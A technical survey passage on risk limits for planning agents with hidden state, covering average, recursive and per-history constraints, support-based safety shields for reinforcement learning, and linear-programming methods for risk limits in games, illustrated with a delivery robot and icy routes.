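The single plan for an average limit led to violations on between a third and three quarters of runs. In the three-tunnel task, even after a reading indicated rocks in the most rewarding tunnel, the plan sent the rover there 51% of the time. Replanning usually reduced both violations and reward, and in three tasks it earned less than the recursive limit. In the cave example, a rover that expects to replan should choose tunnel B from the start, which earns a reward of 10.

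The reward lost to the recursive limit is harder to measure from these results. The loss ranges from 2% in the medium rock-sampling task to 39% in the large one, but some of it comes from the planner. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit until it no longer mattered, ARCS reached a reward of 14.9 on the medium task in five minutes, while SARSOP reached 23.9 with no limit. If ARCS stops, its policy provably meets the limit and is nearly optimal, but ARCS may never stop on some problems.

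### A limit that starts afresh

In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) limit a policy's expected discounted cost after every reachable history, as if the run were starting there. The state is visible in their model, each state $s$ has its own limit $\theta(s)$, and past costs do not count.

Suppose the robot without a sensor makes an endless series of trips with a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 0.1 expected discounted collisions. Always taking the fast route gives 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, which exceeds the limit. Under the recursive limit, seven slow trips raise the allowance to 0.1/0.9⁷ ≈ 0.21, and the robot may then take the fast route forever. Under Gan and Mandal's limit, seven slow trips don't raise the allowance, but riskier earlier trips don't lower it either.

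The limit applies before the coin flip, so randomising can still help. But this depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If the model has a separate state for "on the fast route, danger still ahead", with the same limit as the other states, the limit applies again after the flip. The designer therefore has to decide at which moments the limit should apply.

Memory also matters, even though the agent sees the state. In Gan and Mandal's example, a run starts in one of two places with equal probability, and both lead to the same junction. There, the agent can either take a reward of 1 at a cost of 1 or take neither. The limit is 0 at the first starting place and 1 at both the second and the junction. An agent without memory can never take the reward, because it would sometimes do so on a run from the first place. An agent that remembers where it started can take it on every run from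 the second place, for an expected reward of $\gamma/2$. It must also keep to this plan at the junction, because if it came from the first place and replanned under the junction's limit of 1, it would take the reward and break its starting limit of 0.

Finding a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, even if small violations are allowed. Gan and Mandal prove this with 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that a list of conditions holds. Each variable becomes a junction with one action for "true" and one for "false". Some conditions need the variable to be true and others need it to be false, but they all lead to the same junction, and an agent without memory can't base its action on how it got there. Finding its best policy is therefore as hard as solving 3-SAT. An agent with memory can remember which condition led it to the junction and choose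 the action that condition needs.

Policies with memory turn out to be easier to compute. Gan and Mandal use value-set iteration, which stores for each state a set $\mathcal V(s)$ of pairs of expected reward and expected cost. It starts with a box large enough to contain every conceivable pair, and repeatedly shrinks the sets. A pair $v=(v_1,v_2)$ stays in $\mathcal V(s)$ only if its cost $v_2$ is at most $\theta(s)$ and some action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and later pairs $w(a,s')\in\mathcal V(s')$ satisfy

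$$v=\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[\big(r(s,a),c(s,a)\big)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(a,s')\Big].$$

In the example, the junction's set contains the pairs $(p,p)$ for every probability $p$ of taking the reward. Only $(0,0)$ remains at the first starting place, while every pair $(\gamma p,\gamma p)$ remains at the second. The iteration has to start from a box that is too large, because the equation also holds when every set is empty.

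The agent picks the pair with the highest reward at the start and treats it as a target. The equation gives the action probabilities and a new target for each possible next state. The agent therefore needs to remember only two numbers, however long the run.

The exact sets can become very complicated, so the practical version rounds them to a grid. The policy it finds earns within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most $\delta$. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$. But with a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted excess of 0.001, a tenth of the robot owner's limit, the grid has about 160 billion points per state. Gan and Mandal's program avoids checking them all by searching only for the corners of each set. Their published demonstration, with four states and five actions, converged in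 37 rounds. The method needs a known model, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of different costs.

### When failing is cheap

An average limit creates a stronger incentive to fail if failed runs take less effort than successful ones. Schmid and colleagues show this for limits on the probability of an unsafe run (joint chance constraints). In their smallest example, an agent can do nothing, which takes no effort and is always unsafe, or exert one unit of effort, which makes the run safe half the time. The required probability of a safe run is 25%. The only optimal policy is to choose between the two by tossing a fair coin, so the agent does nothing on half of all runs.

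Their delivery robot, which sometimes gave up to save energy, did much the same. Across four layouts, its failed runs took an average effort of 0.68 to 0.96, while successful runs took 9 to 16. On most failed runs, the robot stayed near its starting point. In one layout, they also varied the required probability of success. Lowering it did not reduce the effort of successful runs and only increased the number of runs on which the robot stayed put.

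The remedy is to minimise the effort of successful runs only. If the effort of failed runs were just ignored, however, the robot could improve its score by making a high-effort run fail. Schmid and colleagues therefore also let the controller leave a high-effort successful run out of the score, but that run then no longer counts towards the required number of successes. A second optimisation can pick the safest of the equally good policies. In the small example, that policy always makes the effort, which doubles the probability of a safe run to 50%.

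The remedy reduced the average effort of successful runs by 1% to 24%, depending on the layout, with the required success rate still at 60%. A run counted as a failure if the robot entered a forbidden area or didn't reach its target in 15 steps. The standard robot mostly failed by not setting out, whereas the robot with the remedy failed while passing close to forbidden areas. If a collision is worse than a missed delivery, the remedy could make matters worse, and the owner should set separate limits for collisions and missed deliveries.

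### When is the average the right thing to limit?

An average limit suits harms that add up over many runs. In the cave example, the average-limit and recursive-limit policies both have an expected cost of 5, but the average-limit policy earns a reward of 12 and the recursive-limit policy earns 10. An operator who has many rovers and only pays for new wheels would lose 2 units of reward per run under the recursive limit and save nothing on wheels. Schmid and colleagues give another example, an office that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C. The harm is mild and reversible, and a cool day can reasonably make up for a warm one.

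An average limit also lets an agent take risks where they gain the most. Suppose the robot has no sensor and carries an urgent parcel on one day in ten, when the fast route is worth an extra 60 instead of the usual 6. Under an average limit of 0.01, the robot can take the fast route on every urgent day and on 44% of the others, for an average gain of 8.4. If the limit applies to each day separately, the robot can take the fast route only half the time on any day, for an average gain of 5.7. Expected collisions are the same in both cases.

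Sometimes a stricter limit is impossible to meet. If the slow route also caused a collision with probability 0.03 on ice, its risk after an "icy" reading would be 0.015, and no policy could stay within a limit of 0.01 after every reading. Yet the overall risk of always taking the slow route would be only 0.006. Haviv preferred limits that hold on every run, but no policy in Haviv's example can meet such a limit. Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should cover only the consequences of decisions the agent controls.

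The case for per-history limits is strongest when the harm is irreversible and falls on different people in different runs. A pedestrian who meets the robot after an "icy" reading gains nothing from its caution on dry days. The owner would also find it hard to explain a collision if the robot had calculated a risk above the limit and had a safer route available. Gan and Mandal similarly argue that a low risk averaged over all runs from the start is not enough once a robot reaches a crowded area.

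Per-history limits do not prevent high-cost runs caused by bad luck. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the average cost of the worst tenth of runs in simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25. On one task, policies trained with CPO had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 139. These figures do not show whether the robot could have foreseen the bad runs. When they tightened the constraints in several ways, including giving the agent its remaining budget as an input, the reward fell almost to zero and the worst tenth still averaged far above 25. But on simulated running robots, they brought the worst tenth within the limit and kept a high reward. They suggest that tightening the constraints works only where a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding.

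An owner can also combine an average limit with a per-history one. If the robot must keep its average risk within 0.01 and its risk after any reading within 0.015, it can take the fast route after 30% of "icy" readings. It then earns 8.66 instead of 8.80, and its average risk falls to 0.0088.

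## When can unsafe actions be ruled out without seeing the state?

Average, per-history and hard limits are equivalent when the limit is zero and costs are never negative. A policy whose overall risk is zero cannot have a positive risk after any history it can reach. A limit of zero also requires less knowledge than other limits, because the agent has to know which states are possible but not how likely they are.

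To see why, suppose policy $\pi$ starts with belief $b$. Its probability of ever entering an unsafe state is

$$\mathbb P_\pi(\text{unsafe}\mid b)=\sum_s b(s)\,\mathbb P_\pi(\text{unsafe}\mid s).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if the risk is zero from every state with $b(s)>0$. These states form the belief support, and any other belief with the same support gives the same answer. The exact transition and observation probabilities don't matter either, because a run is possible whenever each of its steps has positive probability. Instead of applying Bayes' rule, the agent can simply update the support $B$ after action $a$ and observation $o$:

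$$B'=\{\,s' : Z(o\mid s',a)>0\ \text{ and }\ P(s'\mid s,a)>0\ \text{ for some } s\in B\,\}.$$

The delivery robot's 80% sensor can give either reading on either kind of road, so "icy" and "dry" both stay in the support after any reading. The fast route might end in a collision, so a limit of zero leaves only the slow route, with a reward of 4. A sensor that is right 99.9% of the time gives the same result. A perfect sensor lets the robot go fast on the 80% of days that are dry, for an average reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8.

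An imperfect sensor can still help if its only errors are false alarms. Suppose it always reports "icy" on ice, and also on 20% of dry days. A "dry" reading, which comes on 64% of days, then rules out ice, and the robot earns 4 + 6 × 0.64 = 7.84.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The following algorithm finds out whether a safe policy exists:

1. Start from the set of states in which a run can begin. Apply the update for every action and every possible observation until no new supports appear.
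2. Discard every support that contains an unsafe state.
3. Discard every support that has no safe action left, meaning that each action could lead, after some possible observation, to a discarded support.
4. Repeat step 3 until it discards nothing more.

If the starting support survives, the agent can stay safe for ever by taking, at each step, any action that leads only to surviving supports.

Suppose a shortcut leads over a hill, and either the north slope or the south slope is icy. The robot doesn't know which, and once at the top it has to go down one of them. The hilltop support has two members, "north icy" and "south icy". Neither is a collision, so step 2 keeps this support. But either way down might end in a collision, so step 3 discards it. At the depot, "climb the hill" now leads to a discarded support, so the robot may take only the slow route.

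Each of the two hilltop states has a safe way down, but no single action is safe in both, so checking each state separately would miss this danger. If a sign at the depot shows which slope is icy, the robot reaches the top knowing which state it is in and can take the safe slope. It has to remember the sign, but it never needs to store more than the current support, which takes one bit per state.

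### Certain safety and almost certain safety

A problem with $n$ states can have up to $2^n-1$ supports, so the algorithm may take exponential time. No method can always avoid this, because the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-hard problems this is only widely believed. If the state is visible, every support contains a single state and the algorithm is fast. The difficulty is intermediate for an agent with no observations. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics (Full Version)*, list deciding whether such an agent has a sequence of actions that succeeds with certainty as PSPACE-complete.

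The algorithm also shows that the lowest achievable risk cannot be arbitrarily small without being zero. Suppose step 3 discards the starting support on its $K$-th pass. Whatever a deterministic policy does, some possible observation then leads to a support that the algorithm discarded earlier. Within $K$ steps, at least one possible run therefore ends in an unsafe state. If $\beta$ is the smallest positive probability of a single step, including its observation, and $b_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the starting belief, then

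$$\text{risk}\;\ge\; b_{\min}\,\beta^{K}.$$

Randomising cannot lower this risk. If the two slopes are equally likely to be icy, a robot on the hilltop faces a risk of at least 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. In general, $K$ can be as large as the number of supports, so the bound may be tiny, but it is never zero. An agent that can get arbitrarily close to certain safety can therefore make safety certain.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) use this gap to prove a hardness result in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average*. They make the unsafe states permanent. At each safe step, the agent receives a reward of 1 and has a chance of returning to the start. If it can guarantee safety, its long-run average reward is 1. Otherwise, it faces at least the same minimum risk after each reset, so it eventually fails and its average is 0. Estimating the best average to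 within any error below 1/2 is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the agent can guarantee safety. At every step, the agent also has a chance of learning the exact state, so occasional clear observations don't make the problem easy.

Reaching a goal differs from staying safe because success can come arbitrarily close to certain without ever being certain. Suppose a parcel belongs behind one of two doors, and a robot has one attempt to deliver it. The robot can first take as many readings as it likes, each right 80% of the time. If it waits until one door leads by five readings, it chooses the wrong door with probability 1/1,025, and waiting for a larger lead reduces this further. But no finite number of readings makes the choice certain, and if the robot waits for ever, it never delivers the parcel. If it only had to avoid the wrong door, it could keep the parcel.

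Supports are enough to decide whether an agent can reach a goal with probability one, but not to decide whether it can satisfy some other rules. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that amounts to a machine that breaks down sooner or later without any signal. The support, which is the set of states the machine could be in, soon becomes "working or broken" and stays that way, so it doesn't show that a breakdown is eventually certain. A planner that used only supports could wrongly conclude that the machine is broken on only finitely many days. Belly and colleagues prove that supports are enough for these rules too if every transition has some chance of revealing the exact state.

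### What is undecidable about a positive limit?

The probabilities matter again when the limit is above zero. No algorithm can decide, for every finite-state problem and every limit $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1, whether some policy keeps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state below $\delta$ on an endless run.

The word "endless" is essential, because for a fixed number of steps a computer can list every history.

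The undecidability also depends on cases where the lowest achievable risk is exactly $\delta$. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if some policy keeps the risk below $\delta$, then so does one with finite memory. An algorithm can therefore bound the lowest achievable risk from both sides. The lowest risk over the first $t$ steps is a lower bound, which rises towards the true value as $t$ grows. The risk of any finite-memory policy is an upper bound, and the best one found so far falls towards the true value as the search continues. Eventually both bounds lie on the same side of $\delta$, unless the lowest achievable risk equals $\delta$. Even when it doesn't, there is no useful limit on how long the search takes.

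The published proof of the finite-memory result needs a small repair because it relies on a false lemma, that almost every run that stays safe for ever reaches a belief from which the agent can guarantee safety. For example, suppose a robot has to drive every day and its brakes are faulty with probability 0.5. Faulty brakes cause a crash with probability 0.5 each day, and sound brakes never do. Half of all runs stay safe for ever. But after $n$ days without a crash, the probability of a fault is $1/(2^n+1)$, which is never zero, so the robot never reaches a belief from which it can guarantee safety. The theorem still holds because the robot's belief gets arbitrarily close to such a belief, and the agent can then act as if it had reached it, at an arbitrarily small extra risk.

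When an agent has to reach a goal, even approximate answers can't be computed in general. Chatterjee and Chmelík recall that no algorithm can always tell whether an agent without observations can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1.

| Question about an endless run with hidden state | Status |
|---|---|
| Can the agent stay safe with probability one? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it bring safety arbitrarily close to certain? | EXPTIME-complete (the same question) |
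| Can it keep the risk below a given $\delta$ between 0 and 1? | undecidable |
| What is the lowest risk, to within a given error? | computable, with no useful time bound |
| Can it reach a goal with probability one? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it bring success arbitrarily close to certain? | undecidable |

### Searching for a policy that meets a positive limit

Chakraborty and colleagues also built a method, CPLUS, that searches for finite-memory policies and checks them. A planner suggests an action for each history that comes up, and a learning algorithm fits a small controller to these suggestions. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities, calculates the controller's risk. If the risk is too high, the model checker returns a set of unsafe runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit. CPLUS searches these runs for a history where the controller and planner choose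 different actions, corrects the controller there, and repeats the process.

In their worked example, a robot on a grid sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The probability that the robot stays on the grid and out of the bad cells forever must be above 0.7. The first controller always moves right, which takes the robot off the grid in four moves with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The second controller has four memory states. It moves right three times, then goes up and down between two safe cells of different colours. The three moves right all succeed with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

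A controller that passes the final check meets the limit even if the planner is poor. But CPLUS may fail or never stop. It is guaranteed to finish only if the planner's choices meet the limit with a margin and a finite controller can reproduce them.

CPLUS had mixed results on random grids with holes, where the robot had to stay safe with probability above 0.5. It solved all five 5 × 5 grids but only two of five at 10 × 10, one at 15 × 15 and none at 20 × 20. PAYNT, an existing tool, solved 19 of these 20 grids in about a hundredth of a second each. It tries small controllers first, and a controller without memory was usually enough on these grids.

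CPLUS did better on tasks that need more memory. In one, a robot had to move right 50 times and then down, with a required success probability of 0.99. CPLUS found a controller with 53 memory states in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none in ten minutes. A third tool, Storm, found a randomised policy for this task in about a second, but failed on every grid with holes. The grid tests allowed risks of up to 0.5 or 0.8, so they are weak evidence of how the tools would perform under a limit like the robot owner's 0.01.

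### From safe supports to a shield

With a limit of zero, a shield can track the support and remove every action that might lead out of the safe supports. A learning algorithm can then choose freely among the remaining actions, so the designer doesn't have to choose a policy in advance. This is action masking based on the support instead of the visible state. If the model is correct, the agent is safe from the first training step onward.

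A shield that enforces only safety would allow the robot to stand still forever. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) therefore also requires that the agent can still reach its goal with probability one. A policy that keeps giving every permitted action a positive probability will then eventually reach the goal, but there is no limit on how long it takes.

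Junges and colleagues avoid listing all the supports. Their method uses a constraint solver to look for simple policies that choose each action from the current observation alone. Each policy it finds proves that a batch of supports is safe. The solver can then treat these supports as goals when it looks for further policies, and it continues until it finds nothing new. The method may miss some safe supports, which makes the shield more restrictive than necessary but never unsafe. They found no sign of missed supports in their benchmarks. The table shows some of their results for robots on square grids.

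| Task | States | Possible supports | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the exit of a maze with traps, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 s |
| The same maze task, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 s |
| Cross a grid without running out of fuel, 6 × 6 | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 s |
| Collect a valuable rock, not a dangerous one, 6 × 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s |
| Reach an exit and evade a faster robot, 7 × 7 | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 613 s |

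The number of supports depends mainly on how many states look alike. In the smaller maze, the robot observes only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or neither. About 30 cells look the same to it, so they could form about a billion (2³⁰) supports. A method that covers every support with standard model-checking software finished on only three of the twelve benchmarks within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory.

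A larger safe set gives the agent more freedom. In the 8 × 8 maze, the solver found one safe policy, which covered 4.5 × 10⁹ supports, in less than a second. Running the solver to completion took 30 seconds and raised the number of supports covered to 3.8 × 10¹⁴.

### What shields do for learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined these shields with five deep reinforcement learning algorithms on six tasks. The table gives the number of violations for one algorithm, REINFORCE, averaged over the tasks. Training lasted 5,000 runs, with at most one violation per run.

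| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 runs | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually after 1,000 runs | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theory. The last two rows show that a shield, like a mask, has to stay on after training if no violations are allowed. Removing it gradually causes far fewer violations than removing it suddenly. Giving the agent the support as an extra input, without a shield, helped it learn but did not make it safe.

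Shields also sped up learning when rewards were rare. In the maze, an agent that moved at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it regularly had successes to learn from. The benefit was small in the task with the faster robot, where random moves reached the exit on about 1% of runs without a shield and 8% with one. In that task the agent could also scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked two directions and the agent scanned, which reduced the number of states it could be in.

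A shield can also reduce performance. In the fuel task, an agent without a shield sometimes reached its goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank. The shielded agent had to turn back and recharge, so it did worse when runs were very short.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) adds the same safe supports to POMCP, a planner that simulates possible futures before each action. The planner stores only the set of safe supports and checks each action when it comes up. It can remove forbidden actions in advance, or backtrack when the search reaches one.

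### Building a shield in parts

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a large problem into smaller parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. Each part also includes the states just across its border, and a run that reaches one of them counts as leaving the part. The designer computes a shield for each part, and the agent may take an action only if every local shield permits it. The table compares the time taken to compute these shields with the time taken to compute a single shield for the whole problem. A timeout means more than 100,000 seconds.

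| Task | States in the whole problem | Single shield | Local shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze, 20 × 20 | 401 | timeout | 1,605 s |
| Fuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Evade a faster robot, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept a robot, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept a robot, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timeout | 4,601 s |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu say this lets a shield handle problems two orders of magnitude larger. Where they report state counts, the largest gain within one task is about fivefold, from 9,690 to 49,235 states.

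Agents with local shields had no violations either. They succeeded on 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for a single shield and 25% for no shield. After training, both kinds of shield reached 95%. The violation counts without a shield, 3,153 and 1,023, are probably not new measurements, because they are identical to those in the 2022 paper, which averaged over six tasks instead of four.

The safety theorem for local shields proves that no permitted sequence of actions enters an unsafe state, but not that the agent always has a permitted action. Suppose the designer puts the two hilltop states, "north icy" and "south icy", in different parts. One local shield then permits only the south slope and the other only the north slope, so a robot at the top has no action that both shields permit. A single shield would have kept the robot off the hill. A designer who uses local shields should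 therefore check for such dead ends, or divide the problem so that states the agent might confuse are in the same part.

### If the list of possibilities is wrong

A shield needs a correct list of possible transitions and observations, but it doesn't need their probabilities. It would work even if an opponent chose among the listed outcomes. A missing transition can make any shield unsafe. Carr, Junges and colleagues prove that extra transitions don't make a shield unsafe, though they can make it too cautious. If the shield must also keep the goal within reach, the list of transitions has to be exact, because the agent might otherwise rely on a transition that doesn't exist.

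In both papers, Carr and coauthors computed their shields from the same models they used to simulate the runs. The zero violation counts therefore show only that the shields work when the list is right.

The shield's inferences stay correct until an event occurs that is not on the list. If such an event has probability at most $q$ at each step, the risk over $T$ steps is at most $Tq$.

For example, suppose the designer believes that the robot's sensor never reports "dry" on ice, but it does so on 1% of icy days. The probability of ice with a "dry" reading is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 per trip, which is an upper bound on the risk. The actual risk is a tenth of that, 0.0002, because the fast route causes a collision on 10% of icy days. This is well below the owner's limit of 0.01 per trip, but over 10,000 trips the chance of at least one collision is about 86%.

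The designer has to leave remote possibilities out of the model. On a real road even the slow route can end in a collision, and if the model included that, no support would be safe and the shield would permit nothing. The total probability of the omitted possibilities is a risk that the shield does not cover. A shield with a limit of zero in the model can therefore suit an owner who accepts a small positive risk in reality, provided the designer has good evidence for $q$.

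Sometimes the robot can detect an error in the list. Suppose the ice stays as it is all day and the list treats the sensor as perfect. After a "dry" reading, the support contains only "dry". If the next reading is "icy", no state fits both readings and the support becomes empty, which proves that the list is wrong. The robot should then have a fallback, such as taking the slow route, because an empty support gives the shield no basis for permitting any action. But if the sensor gives the same wrong reading all day, the support never becomes empty and the robot gets no warning.

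## How can one player in a game with hidden information be held to a limit?

A shield with a limit of zero keeps the robot safe even if an opponent decides which of the listed outcomes happens. A positive limit is harder to enforce because it depends on probabilities, and an opponent who knows the robot's policy can choose whatever makes an accident most likely.

Game theorists call a policy in such a game a strategy and describe the game as a tree. Each node is a position, which includes everything that has happened so far. At each position, one of the players or chance makes a move, and the chance moves have known probabilities. The branches end in the possible outcomes, each with a payoff. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. When players cannot see everything, the player to move knows only the current information set, which is a set of positions that player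 cannot tell apart. A strategy gives the probability of each move at each of the player's information sets.

### Sequences instead of single moves

Suppose the robot takes a hill road with probability $p$ and, once on it, takes a steep shortcut with probability $q$. The shortcut causes a collision with probability 0.1, so the overall risk is $0.1\,pq$, and a limit of 0.01 requires $pq\le 0.1$. The strategies $(p,q)=(1,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,1)$ both meet this limit exactly. But averaging their move probabilities gives 0.55 for each move and a risk of about 0.03, which exceeds the limit. The permitted strategies therefore do not form a convex set, and a search among them can get stuck.

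Von Stengel's slides, *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, present the standard solution, which replaces each product of move probabilities with a single variable. For every sequence $\sigma$ of the player's own moves, $x_\sigma$ is the product of the probabilities of those moves. In the example, $x_{\text{hill}}=p$ and $x_{\text{hill, shortcut}}=pq$. Averaging the two strategies in these variables gives $x_{\text{hill}}=0.55$ and $x_{\text{hill, shortcut}}=0.1$. The risk is still 0.01, and the robot takes the shortcut on 0.1/0.55 ≈ 18% of its trips along the hill road.

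The variables have to satisfy a few linear equations. The empty sequence has probability 1. At each information set $I$, which the player reaches by the sequence $\sigma_I$, the continuations must add up to the probability of getting there:

$$x_\emptyset=1,\qquad \sum_a x_{\sigma_I a}=x_{\sigma_I},\qquad x\ge 0 .$$

In matrix form this is $Ex=e$ and $x\ge0$, called the sequence form. Its equations serve the same purpose as the balance equations for visits in a visible-state problem. The probability of a move is the probability of the sequence ending in that move divided by the probability of the sequence before it.

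The equations make sense only if every position in an information set follows the same sequence of the player's own moves. This condition, called perfect recall, holds for any player who never forgets a past move or observation. The sequence form is also compact, since a player with two moves at each of 13 information sets has 8,192 deterministic strategies but only 27 sequences.

Davis, Waugh and Bowling (2019), in *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints*, place their limits on sequences for this reason. Suppose an unsafe event depends only on the player's own moves and on chance, and the opponent cannot influence what the player observes. The opponent's probabilities then drop out of the calculation, and

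$$\mathbb P(\text{unsafe})=\sum_\sigma c_\sigma\,x_\sigma ,$$

where $c_\sigma$ is the probability that chance turns the sequence $\sigma$ into an unsafe outcome. The limit is a single linear inequality. The condition on observations matters, because if the robot takes the shortcut whenever it sees a green flag, an opponent who controls the flag controls the risk.

### An opponent who ices the road

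In this version of the example, the opponent controls the danger. The robot can take one of two fast routes, north or south, which each earn 10, or the safe slow route, which earns 4. Every night the opponent ices one of the fast routes, and the robot cannot see which. A trip on the iced route ends in a collision with probability 0.1, and the other fast route is harmless.

If the robot takes the north route with probability $x_N$ and the south route with probability $x_S$, its risk is $0.1\,x_N$ when the opponent ices the north and $0.1\,x_S$ when the opponent ices the south. To keep its risk within 0.01 in both cases, it must use each route on at most 10% of days. It therefore travels fast on 20% of days and earns 4 + 6 × 0.2 = 5.2. If it used just one route, it could travel fast on only 10% of days and would earn 4.6.

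| Situation | Fast trips | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes equally, opponent cannot see the draw | 20% | 5.2 |
| One fast route only | 10% | 4.6 |
| Opponent sees the draw before icing | 10% | 4.6 |
| Limit of zero | none | 4 |

An opponent who sees the draw first will always ice the route the robot is about to take. Every fast trip then has a risk of 0.1, and using two routes gives no advantage over using one. Keeping the draw secret is therefore worth 0.6 per trip. With ten fast routes, of which the opponent ices one, secrecy would be worth 5.4, because the robot could travel fast every day, taking each route on a tenth of days, and earn 10, but would still earn only 4.6 if the opponent saw the draw.

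Only the result of the draw has to be secret. The opponent can know the probabilities, because the even split gives the same risk whichever route is iced. A fixed schedule could replace randomising against chance, but it is no better than a visible draw against an opponent who can work it out. A recorded random seed still lets an investigator reconstruct the robot's choices, but nobody outside may read it before the trip.

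Treating the opponent as chance is also risky. Suppose the owner assumes that each fast route is iced on half of all days. Every fast trip then appears to have a risk of 0.05, and taking the north route on 20% of days looks as safe as splitting those trips evenly between the fast routes. But an opponent who always ices the north would double the overall risk of the north-only plan from 0.01 to 0.02. Splitting the trips protects the robot from this and is no worse if the owner's assumption is right.

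### From every opponent to one linear program

In general, let $y$ contain the probabilities of the opponent's sequences, which satisfy their own equations $Fy=f$ and $y\ge0$. For each pair of sequences, one for each player, let the matrix $C$ hold the probability that chance turns that pair into an unsafe outcome. The risk is then $x^\top C y$, and a limit $d$ against every opponent requires

$$\max_{y\ge 0,\;Fy=f}\; x^\top C\,y\;\le\; d .$$

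For any one opponent strategy $y$, the limit is a linear inequality in $x$. The player has to satisfy the inequalities for every $y$ at once, and the solutions to any collection of linear inequalities form a convex set. The average of two strategies that meet the limit, taken in sequence form, therefore meets it too. Checking only the opponent's deterministic strategies would be enough, since a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the opponent's strategy set, but the number of deterministic strategies can grow exponentially with the size of the game tree.

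Linear programming duality avoids listing them. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. When $x$ is fixed, finding the opponent's most harmful strategy is a linear program, so

$$\max_{y\ge 0,\;Fy=f} x^\top C\,y\;=\;\min_{v:\;F^\top v\,\ge\, C^\top x} f^\top v .$$

Every $v$ that satisfies the inequalities on the right gives an upper bound on the risk, and the smallest such bound equals the risk. The limit therefore holds if and only if some $v$ satisfies $F^\top v\ge C^\top x$ and $f^\top v\le d$. Both conditions are linear in $x$ and $v$ together.

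Von Stengel uses the same step for payoffs, and traces this treatment of constrained zero-sum games to work by Charnes in 1953. With $A$ for the matrix of the player's expected payoffs, applying the step to both payoff and risk gives the complete program:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{x,u,v}\quad & f^\top u\\ \text{subject to}\quad & Ex=e,\quad x\ge 0,\\ & F^\top u\le A^\top x,\\ & F^\top v\ge C^\top x,\quad f^\top v\le d .\end{aligned}$$

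Here $f^\top u$ is the reward the player can guarantee, and $f^\top v$ is a ceiling on the risk. The opponent who reduces the reward most may differ from the one who raises the risk most, but the guarantee and the ceiling hold against both. The program grows in proportion to the size of the game tree. For a limit on expected cost, the entries of $C$ are costs weighted by the chance probabilities.

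The vector $v$ has one entry for the start and one for each of the opponent's information sets. In the icing game, an opponent who cannot see the draw has a single information set, and the conditions are

$$v_1\ge 0.1\,x_N,\qquad v_1\ge 0.1\,x_S,\qquad v_0\ge v_1,\qquad v_0\le 0.01 .$$

The larger of the two risks has to be within the limit. An opponent who sees the draw has a separate information set after each result, and the conditions become

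$$v_N\ge 0.1\,x_N,\qquad v_S\ge 0.1\,x_S,\qquad v_0\ge v_N+v_S,\qquad v_0\le 0.01 .$$

The two risks together must now stay within the limit, so the robot can make only half as many fast trips.

### Does randomising help against an opponent?

An agent that faces only chance and remembers its history can be as safe as possible without randomising. The same is true against any particular opponent, but the safest deterministic strategy depends on the opponent. If the robot had to travel fast every day, either route alone would have a worst-case risk of 0.1. Choosing between them by a secret coin toss would have a risk of 0.05 against every opponent.

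Chatterjee and colleagues classify two-player games by whether randomising can raise the highest probability of success that a player can guarantee. It cannot when the players take turns and both see everything. In the other classes they consider, where the players move at the same time or at least one has a partial view, randomised strategies can do strictly better.

If the limit is zero and the robot's only aim is to avoid unsafe states, randomising does not help it. The argument for hard limits still applies against an opponent, because removing some of a strategy's possible moves cannot create a new run.

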